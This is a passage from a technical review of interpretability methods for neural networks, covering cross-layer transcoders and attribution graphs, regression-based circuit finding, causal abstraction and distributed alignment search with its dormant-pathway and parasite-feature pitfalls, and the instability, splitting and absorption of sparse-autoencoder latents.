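Here z_k holds the latents at layer k, and W_dec(k→ℓ) gives their contributions to layer ℓ. Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs. On a prompt about capital cities, a graph from ordinary transcoders contained a chain of seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed them into latents at the first layer.

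Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they replaced all the MLPs in the smaller model with the transcoders, its most likely next word stayed the same in about half of the test cases. These cases were fairly hard, since the original model was right but less than 80% confident. To reproduce all the original activations and outputs exactly, they built a separate version for each prompt and added back the error at every layer.

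They also froze two things at the values they had on that prompt. One was the attention patterns, which determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. The other was the set of numbers by which the network divides activations to keep their size steady. With these fixed, every latent's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the words of the prompt, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs. An edge from node s to node t has the value:

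A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the strength of s, and w(s→t) is the sum over all direct routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention. Suppose one latent has strength 3 and weight 0.5, another has strength 2 and weight −0.25, and an error node contributes 0.4. The later latent then receives 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, and it becomes active if its threshold is below 1.4.

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an explanation cannot be traced back past it. Ameisen and colleagues measure the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the words of the prompt; the rest starts at error nodes. In a comparison illustrated with graphs of a single prompt, this share was 61% for a cross-layer transcoder and 37% for ordinary transcoders. It can be much lower on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled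 spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show why the model refused.

Freezing attention hides other steps. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show the more interesting step of how the model formed the attention pattern that picked out that token.

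Researchers can nevertheless test predictions based on the graphs. For the sum 36 + 59, one path in Haiku works out the approximate size of the answer, while another works out its last digit from 6 and 9. Reversing the sign of the latents for the 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 would make sense if the model had added 9 to 9. But reversing the sign of the latents for the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, so the individual answers are hard to interpret.

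Across many pairs of latents, the influence predicted by the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier latent. Predictions got worse over longer distances, as errors built up from layer to layer. These experiments also froze the attention patterns, so they don't test that simplification. In a companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study nine kinds of behaviour in Haiku.

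### Finding edges by regression

Estimating effects with gradients remains expensive for large dictionaries. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, instead record the latents on many inputs and use regression to find the edges. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts the latents at a later point in the network as weighted sums of the latents at an earlier point:

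loss = squared prediction error + λ × total size of the weights

The penalty sets most of the weights to zero, and the remaining weights are the edges. The method uses latents, unchanged, from SAEs that other researchers had already trained.

Yin and colleagues first tested CircuitLasso on 17 small transformers with known circuits, using the networks' ordinary components as nodes. Its circuits differed from the correct ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for the best gradient method. It took 16 seconds per network, while the gradient method took 49. There are no known circuits of SAE latents to check against, so this accuracy might not carry over to them.

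Regression can't distinguish a correlation between latents from a real influence, and a case study on GPT-2 small illustrates the risk. Most of the edges that Yin and colleagues discuss seem sensible, such as a chain of latents for words ending in "-self" that runs from layer 8 to layer 12. But one edge leads from a latent for hunger and thirst to a latent for "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this a spurious correlation, which probably arises because the two often occur in the same sentences. Changing the first latent and observing the second could test whether the influence is real.

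They also repeated the experiment with biographies on Gemma-2-9B, a much larger model than Pythia-70M. Finding the latents took 107 seconds and accuracy after retraining was 96.9%, compared with 908 seconds and 96.0% for SHIFT. These results are weak evidence about the quality of the circuits, because the experiment used latents from a single layer. A simple classifier that used a few SAE latents reached 95.0% without any circuit.

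### Where the units become fixed

In all these dictionary-based methods, researchers fix their units when they finish training the dictionary. The encoder and decoder weights don't change after that, so researchers can only choose among existing latents and the edges between them. If a circuit fails an ablation test, they can lower the threshold, add latents to the circuit or attribute the difference to error nodes, but none of this changes what any latent represents.

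The example of coloured shapes shows how this can go wrong. There, the SAE loss was lower with latents for combinations such as "red square" than with separate latents for colours and shapes. Suppose a later neuron has the value 1 whenever the shape is red. A circuit that includes only the "red square" latent fails when tested on red circles. Adding the "red circle" latent makes the circuit pass every test, even though the dictionary still has no latent for "red".

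A penalty on edges would have selected the other dictionary. Each combination has strength √2, so the two edges need weights of about 0.71 each, or 1.41 in total, while a single edge from "red" needs a weight of 1. The two stages would therefore select different units, and the first stage determines the units only because it runs first. CircuitLasso has a penalty on edges, but the penalty can't affect which dictionary is chosen.

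Researchers sometimes adjust the units by hand. Ameisen and colleagues group latents that play the same part in a graph and treat each group as one unit. On a prompt about an acronym, three latents responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered was that the word begins with "D". Grouping can merge latents like these, much as over-segmented pieces are merged in handwriting recognition, but it can't split a latent that combines two things the network uses separately. Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that produced all the groups they needed, and they did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain.

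Circuits can also help researchers choose between whole dictionaries. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes carried a smaller share of the effect when the SAEs were better, and suggested using that share to measure SAE quality. Ameisen and colleagues used their graph scores to compare types of transcoder. Researchers can respond to a poor score by training another dictionary, but the score doesn't show which latents to change. The handwriting systems of LeCun and colleagues, by contrast, used the error on a misread word to directly adjust the weights that had scored its letters.

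## Algorithm first, units second

Researchers can also start by guessing the algorithm that a network might be using, then search for the parts of the network that hold the algorithm's variables and test the match by experiment. Those parts become the units. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes this approach.

### Swapping an intermediate value

Their example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. A person might add x and y first, then add z. The hypothesis is that the network does the same, and that some part of it, L, holds x + y.

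To test this, researchers run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), for which it outputs 6, and on a source input, (4, 5, 6). They then run the base input again, but replace the activation of L with the one from the source run. This is called an interchange intervention. If L holds x + y, the swap changes that sum from 3 to 9, and the network adds the third number of the base input, 3, and outputs 12.

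An output of 12 would not show that L holds x + y. Every number in the source is 3 larger than in the base, so the network would also output 12 if L held x + z or y + z. A source of (4, 6, 8) would produce a different output under each of the three hypotheses.

| If L holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 9 + 3 = 12 | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| x + z | 10 + 2 = 12 | 12 + 2 = 14 |
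| y + z | 11 + 1 = 12 | 14 + 1 = 15 |

A complete test of L would cover all one million pairs of inputs. If the network and the algorithm agree on every swap of every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description that stays correct when someone changes the variables. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general theory that breaks the simplification into three operations: leaving out some of the network's variables, merging others, and merging some of their values.

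Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

### Searching for a rotation

The 2021 method matched each variable to a group of neurons, which fails if a variable is spread across neurons that also hold something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a small network that computes "p and q", where 1 means true and 0 means false:

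h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

A positive output means true, and the network is right on all four inputs. Neither h₁ nor h₂ holds p or q alone, but rotating the two coordinates by 20 degrees gives exactly p and q. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping p should make the answer true. Swapping h₁ raises h₁ only from −0.34 to 0.60, and the output is −0.26, which is still false. Swapping the first rotated coordinate instead gives an output of 0.08, which is true.

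Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation. It calculates each swap as follows:

h_new = h_base + R⁻¹ P R (h_source − h_base)

R rotates the activations into new coordinates, P keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable, and R⁻¹ rotates the result back. The program runs the rest of the network from h_new and compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. Gradient descent adjusts R to improve the agreement over many pairs of inputs, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. People still choose the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.

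Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a network with four inputs, w, x, y and z. The right answer is true when "w = x" and "y = z" are both true or both false. The table gives the accuracy of first-layer swaps on the pairs used to train the rotation, where chance is about 50%.

| Proposed intermediate variables | Rotated coordinates | Best groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x, and whether y = z | 100% | 73% |
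| Whether w = x | 90% | 64% |
| The identity of w | 52% | 50% |

In a second experiment, the language model BERT judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found coordinates that seemed to hold whether the first word implies the second, with 100% accuracy. But a second rotation could split these coordinates into one part for each word, with an accuracy of 97% or 98%. The network was storing the two words separately, and swapping both of them also swapped the relation between them. Even perfect accuracy therefore didn't show that the relation was a single unit. In the equality network, the same check stayed at chance, which is better evidence that "w = x" was a single unit.

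### A transcript that may be wrong

DAS resembles forced alignment in speech recognition, with the proposed algorithm in place of the transcript. In both, people supply the units that should be there and the program finds where they are. But whoever writes a transcript has usually listened to the recording, whereas the algorithm is a guess about steps nobody has observed.

DAS will return a rotation even if the proposed algorithm is wrong, just as a speech aligner can place boundaries for the wrong words. The main sign that the algorithm is wrong is a poor score, such as the 52% for the identity of w. Starting with the algorithm therefore avoids the circularity only if wrong algorithms score badly.

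A good score doesn't show that the algorithm is complete, either. In a larger version of the equality network, an algorithm with "w = x" as its only intermediate variable scored 99%, although the network also seemed to compute "y = z". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interventions in general narrow the possible explanations to a class but don't identify a single one. For example, if changing some activations makes a model refuse a request, researchers know that the change works under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the model's mechanism for refusing.

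### Dormant pathways

A swap can also succeed by using a pathway that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, give an example with three hidden neurons, in a network that copies its input x to the output:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = −2h₂ + h₃

The third neuron carries x to the output. The first also holds x but is disconnected from the output. The second could change the output but is dormant because it is always 0.

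The direction v = (1, −1, 0)/√2 combines the first two neurons. With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along v changes the base activation to (3, −2, 1), and the output becomes 4 + 1 = 5, as it would if v carried x. But the disconnected neuron only supplied the difference between the two inputs. The output changed because the swap transferred part of that difference to the dormant neuron.

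Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They used DAS to find a direction that records which of the two names comes first. They searched once inside the MLP of layer 8, which was not part of the known IOI circuit, and once in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each swap reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scores higher on average.

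| What the swap replaced | In the MLP | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself, and swapping the whole MLP activation did not reproduce the effect. Both results suggest a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching the residual stream because the signal has to pass through it.

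The effect was stronger when GPT-2 XL recalled facts. Swapping an MLP's activation along one direction could make the model complete a sentence about one landmark with the location of another, even though swapping the whole activation did almost nothing.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". (Geiger is an author of both papers.) They argue that a network's ordinary activations usually vary partly in directions that later weights ignore, so a correct unit can fail the check too. In the three-neuron network, the obviously correct direction is the third neuron alone. If the part of that direction that the output weights ignore is removed, swapping gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains. The suspect direction v keeps 40% by the same calculation, so the check would favour the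 wrong direction. Wu and colleagues say that the original code also rescaled the remaining part to length 1. In this network, that would restore the full effect for both directions, so the check still couldn't tell them apart.

Wu and colleagues also note that the MLP direction reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues reply in their paper that one component among several can contribute without changing the final answer. The low figure makes the IOI result less worrying, since a researcher would probably have rejected the direction anyway. This argument is weaker against the experiments on facts, where the swaps did change the model's output.

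### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along fixed directions. Researchers could instead search with a curved map, as long as it is invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on how complicated the map is, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

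1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps between values that actual inputs produce. It holds because each activation comes from only one input, so the map can act as a lookup table. The map can recover the input from the activation, calculate whatever variable the algorithm requires, and convert the result of the swap into an activation that gives the right output. The algorithm's steps then take place in the map instead of the network.

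The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a map, but in practice it often does. On the equality task, rotations had worked much less well in later layers, while flexible maps worked almost perfectly in all of them for both algorithms that use equality. Flexible maps still reached over 80% in a network with random weights. With rotations, Geiger and colleagues could not beat chance in small random networks, though they could in very large ones. However, no map did better than about 50% when the proposed variable was the identity of the first input. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were not flexible enough for this variable.

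They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. Flexible maps scored 100% on untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training. A linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

The flexible maps did fail one test, in which Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another. Scores on new kinds of input are therefore much better evidence than scores on more examples of the same kind. But they don't settle how flexible a map should be, and Sutter and colleagues find no principled way to decide. Without a penalty for complexity, the program that treated "thedog" as a single word could also fit the data too well. Penalizing the length of the map's description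 might help, and some researchers have already tried this for simpler tools that read information from activations.

### Linear maps can invent connections

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can find variables that the network does not use. It proposes a deliberately false rule of English: masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent language model would not be expected to use this rule. But its activations differ along one direction according to the subject's gender, and changing them along another direction changes whether the verb is singular or plural. A linear map can link the two directions, much as v linked the disconnected and dormant neurons.

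Rotations limit how strong this link can be, because a swap along one direction can pass at most half of a difference to a dormant direction. Suppose gender is a coordinate g, equal to −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and the verb becomes plural when another coordinate, n, is above 0. The two genders differ by 2 in g, so if n starts at −3, swapping a feminine subject into a masculine sentence can raise n only to −2. A general linear map can instead use the coordinates g and n − 3g. Swapping g while holding n − 3g fixed raises g by 2 and n by 6, so n reaches 3 and the verb becomes plural.

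Sutter and colleagues applied an ordinary rotation, then allowed this kind of stretching in just two coordinates. In the model Pythia-1b, this controlled the verb much better than rotation alone. They call the result a parasite feature.

Sutter and colleagues also found a map for an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed, in which the model adds numbers by carrying a 1 when the last digits sum to more than 9. If Llama-3.1-8B stores the carry as a variable, then when it adds 27 and 64, swapping in the carry from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier searches with rotations had failed to find such a variable, but a slightly more flexible map found coordinates that controlled the answer. But removing these coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.1%. Sutter and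 colleagues could also use the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10.

Language models sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the small drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model never uses those coordinates. Sutter and colleagues therefore also looked at where ordinary inputs lie in the new coordinates. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce the right verb. For the parasite features, inputs with different values are separate, but they all lie where the output stays the same, and only a swap moves them out. This check can expose a false variable even when its swaps score well.

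Another option is to limit stretching. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations using linear maps that cannot make any vector longer, in either direction. A limit like this would rule out the map in the gender example, but not every parasite feature. Sutter and colleagues prove that these features can also occur with rotations, under stricter conditions.

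Limits on the map also don't help researchers choose the algorithm. People proposed all the algorithms in these experiments. HyperDAS, a 2025 method, uses a second network to automate part of the search for units, but a better search can't correct a wrong algorithm.

### Known variables as a standard for dictionaries

When researchers already know a task's variables, they can use them to judge sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used three variables: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of each variable, they calculated a direction from averages:

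u(other name = Mary) = average activation when the other name is Mary − average activation overall

The result is a supervised dictionary, which approximates every activation as a sum:

activation ≈ overall average + u(other name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

To make the network act as if the other name were John, researchers subtract the direction for Mary and add the one for John. Choosing these directions without regard to their effect on the output protects against the dormant pathways that DAS can find. A dormant direction has nearly the same value on every input, so it almost cancels out when researchers subtract one average from the other.

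Makelov and colleagues tested whether the supervised dictionary's approximations kept the information the network needs for the task, whether editing one variable changed the output as expected, and whether each direction's meaning matched its effect. The dictionary did well on all three tests, so they used it as a standard for SAEs. An SAE can meet this standard even if it divides the activations differently.

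The researchers trained some SAEs on IOI sentences and others on general text. Both kinds had latents that made sense for the task. Some newer types of SAE, when trained on IOI sentences, let the researchers edit the variables about as well as the supervised dictionary did. This is encouraging, because those SAEs were trained without information about the variables. But SAEs tended to split what seemed to be one concept into many latents, so good control over a variable doesn't mean the SAE represents it as a single unit.

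The standard depends on choosing the right variables, which Makelov and colleagues call a crucial decision. They also tried a more detailed set and found that it approximated the same directions, which gives the original choice some support. The three variables came from the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found using attention heads as units. Makelov and colleagues could therefore judge one set of units only because earlier researchers had worked out the algorithm with another. For most of what language models do, researchers have no such algorithm to start from.

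## Evidence that neither order settles the units

The Apollo Research group that distinguished features of the activations from features of the model argued in 2025 that a dictionary trained on one layer's activations will probably find features of the activations. The group suggested telling the two apart by what they simplify. Features of the activations give the shortest description of the activations, while features of the model give the simplest causal graph of the whole network.

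### Four ways to find the wrong features

Activations can contain patterns that the network never uses. Suppose a network processes two numbers, x and y, separately, but the points (x, y) in the available data all lie on a complicated curve. The activations will trace out the curve, and a dictionary will use latents to describe it, although nothing in the network depends on it.

The network may also use a pattern but divide it differently than an SAE does. If activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, an SAE might cover the curve with 500 latents, one for each short stretch. The network might use only 100 directions, packed closely together where later layers need precision, and the activations don't show where that is.

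Intermediate steps of a calculation can produce directions in a layer's activations that later layers don't use. For example, two neurons can compute the size of a number without its sign. One outputs x when x is positive, the other outputs −x when x is negative, and the next layer adds them. Only one neuron is active at a time, so a sparse dictionary would have a latent for each, but the next layer reads only their sum. In the Apollo researchers' own example, ten neurons approximate x² and the next layer reads only one of the ten directions. A large layer may compute thousands of such functions with overlapping groups of neurons. Latents for the unused directions would be hard to spot, because they would still respond to related inputs and look meaningful.

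The remaining problem is the preference for combinations such as "red square". So far each input has had one colour and one shape. Now suppose a scene contains k colours and k shapes, and each combined latent is active whenever both its properties are present. The combined dictionary then has k² active latents, one for every pairing, while the separate dictionary has 2k.

| Colours and shapes in the scene (k) | Active latents, combined | Active latents, separate |
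|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |

If fewer active latents are better, then combinations are the better units when k = 1 and separate properties are better when k = 3, regardless of what the network does. Its later layers might use colour alone when k = 1, or use "red square" as a single unit when k = 3.

The switch also depends on how one measures sparsity. The basic SAE loss penalises the total strength of the code, not the number of active latents. With perpendicular directions of length 1, rebuilding the scene takes k² combined latents at strength √2/k each, or about 1.41k in total, while the separate latents add up to 2k. The combined latents therefore incur a smaller penalty at every k, as long as the dictionary has room for them. Representing ten colours and ten shapes takes 20 separate latents but 100 combined ones.

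### Replies to the critique

Several commenters accepted the examples but thought they did not justify the group's pessimism. One pointed out that researchers can strengthen or remove a feature, and if the output stays the same, the network probably ignores it. The Apollo researchers answered that an effect on the output isn't enough to show that a direction is the right one. A direction close to a real feature would also have an effect, and nobody knows in advance exactly what the correct effect should be. DAS can also find dormant pathways, which is another reason to be cautious about evidence from interventions.

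Another commenter argued that a readable dictionary is useful even if the network divides things differently. Someone who finds latents for "red square" and "red circle" has learned that the network represents redness, and can combine their effects on a later neuron to get the effect of red. The Apollo researchers replied that the same defence would work for neurons, since neuron values describe the activations without any error and every feature is some combination of neurons. The task is to work out which combinations the network uses, and if that takes information about later layers, activations alone are not enough. The commenter's case rests on the practical difference that people can understand a "red square" latent but not most neurons.

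The two sides seem to have different uses in mind. Readable latents may be enough for a monitor that only has to detect text about weapons, but they are a weaker basis for predicting how the network will combine its features on an unfamiliar input.

The critique also applies to transcoders, as a third commenter noted. If a layer only rotates the points on the unused curve, a transcoder can still predict the layer's output by using latents for pieces of the curve. The Apollo researchers agreed that basic transcoders have this problem.

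In an informal experiment reported in a forum discussion, researchers trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-70M with random weights. The best latents responded to single words, and most had no visible pattern. SAEs trained on the real network looked much better. Readable latents therefore probably reflect something the network learned and not only the data, even if the network divides it up differently.

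### Different seeds, different latents

A method that finds a network's own units should at least find the same units each time it is run. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights.

The order of latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one pairing between two dictionaries. They ran it once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

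Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each, trained on one MLP of the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of latents with a match grew only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many, but not all, of the unmatched latents were noise or hard to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the most similar latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single training run can evidently miss patterns that people would recognise.

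Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. It was lower for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, than for SAEs with the basic sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and the basic sparsity penalty, found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the many local optima of the SAE loss, which would make them an estimation problem that better training might solve. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give evidence that part of the problem is a lack of identifiability. If activations fill a plane evenly, any two perpendicular directions in it describe them equally well, so runs that find the same plane can still find different pairs of directions. The researchers built synthetic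 data with this kind of ambiguity, and SAEs recovered the shared subspace but not the individual features.

They also found that the differences matter less than one would expect from the percentages. In real models, the latents that reappeared across seeds carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next word. The unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

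*Aligned Training* (2026) describes a change to the training procedure that makes both basic and TopK SAEs agree more across runs. It also warns that another method appeared stable because its runs began with the same starting values. But even genuine agreement wouldn't show that the latents are right. In the coloured shapes example, every run could find "red square" because the loss favours it.

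### Splitting in larger dictionaries

The units found also depend on the size of the dictionary. A latent in a small SAE often splits into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Some researchers hoped that this splitting would naturally stop once the dictionary was large enough.

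In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a canonical set of units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic (its members don't divide further). They compared eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE was now counting the same information twice. Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below that threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE therefore lacked some information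 and represented other information more coarsely.

Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, as "red square" resembles both "red" and "square". To test whether such latents could be split into parts, Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents, using each direction as an input in place of an activation. The latent for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Each latent used about four parts on average. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

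This is good evidence that latents in large dictionaries aren't atomic, but not that the parts are the network's real units. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its training, like that of the first, ignored later layers. GPT-2 might well treat Einstein as a single unit when it recalls a fact about him. (Methods that divide up the weights also have to decide when to stop splitting.)

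De Marcken's speech programs had the same difficulty with "watermelon", where the length of the units depended partly on the amount of data. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### Absorption

Splitting can be harmless. A latent for words starting with "L" may split into one for capital "L" and one for lowercase "l", and a researcher can use both. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a less visible failure, in which a general latent remains but stops responding in some of the cases it seems to cover.

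The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" along two perpendicular directions of length 1. Both are present on the word "short", and a single latent for their sum incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, as it did for "red square". On "snake", the "starts with S" latent adds a penalty of 1 either way. The dictionary with the lowest penalty therefore has one latent for "short", which includes the S direction, and another for "starts with S, except *short*".

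Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four synthetic features. An SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent was inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

The same thing happened in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One latent responded to most words that start with S but not to "short". A latent for "short" responded instead, and its direction contained a small component of the S direction. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for "S" as the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. After the researchers took the S component out of the "short" latent, removing the rest of it had no significant effect.

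This experiment goes further than the coloured shapes because it tests what the network uses. The model used a shared S direction for "short", but the dictionary had assigned part of that direction to a latent for one word. A circuit made of these latents would need an extra node for every such exception, and a reader could not tell from the label "starts with S" that the exceptions exist.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their test probably undercounts absorption because it requires the general latent to be completely inactive and a single other latent to activate in its place.

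### Tests with known features

Researchers can check a dictionary directly if they create the features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity.

When every feature was equally common, three of four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

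The correct features of a real network aren't known, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose training they restricted. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values, or let the decoder directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on the usual tests, run mainly on Gemma 2 2B.

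| | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well people's descriptions could fit the latents (automated score) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The scores are poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, but they aren't evidence that trained dictionaries are no better than random ones. In the limited-movement version, each latent had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction. That still allows a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to the start, so the latents could learn a good deal.

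Plascencia (2026) reports an even more negative result in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, and in most settings some features could occur only together with others. In 200 training runs, the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but none recovered the full set of features. None merged two features into one latent either, although the theoretically optimal solution does so in a simple case. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training procedure had the same result.

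These SAEs failed partly because their codes weren't sparse. Between 75 and 123 latents were active on an average input, in a space with only 64 dimensions, so almost any set of directions could have rebuilt the activations. SAEs for language models normally use far fewer active latents than dimensions, so this failure is weak evidence about them. It does show that a proof about the best solution may not describe what training finds.

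### When there is only one answer

*Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives conditions under which the true features are unique for a network trained to classify inputs that come from hidden variables, of which at most k are active at once. The main condition is that every group of 2k or fewer feature directions is linearly independent, so two different codes with k active features cannot produce the same activation. Combined latents for coloured shapes would fail this condition in scenes with two objects, because "red square" plus "blue circle" gives the same total as "red circle" plus "blue square".

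Under these conditions, the part of the activation that the classifier's output weights use is enough to recover the hidden variables. The theorem is encouraging for SAEs, but it concerns the variables that generated the data, and a network might compute with different ones.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the fullest case for a single correct dictionary. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of a few features, that those features can be worked out from the activation, and that all combinations occur with varying strengths. They prove that no other dictionary can then describe the activations exactly while using fewer features per input. A smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least twice as many features per input.

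The coloured shapes break this theorem's assumptions, so they don't contradict it. Red never occurs with blue, and each property always has strength 1. If redness and squareness varied independently, a single latent for "red square" could no longer reproduce both.

A second theorem predicts that even a dictionary that is too small will recover the most common features if it has the right sparsity. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had close matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. The overlap was at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without a sparsity requirement.

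The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting will return in even larger dictionaries. This happened with a latent for words starting with "a", which got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more latents per input, so overly strict sparsity may cause much of the splitting.

These findings fit the seed experiments better than they first appear to. Paulo and Belrose found that the latents missing from every other run tended to be the rarest, and Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs mostly recover common features. A dictionary's common latents may therefore be fairly reliable. But the embedding experiments can't show that these latents are units of computation, because an embedding is the network's final output and no later layer uses it.

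### Counting the explanations of a small network

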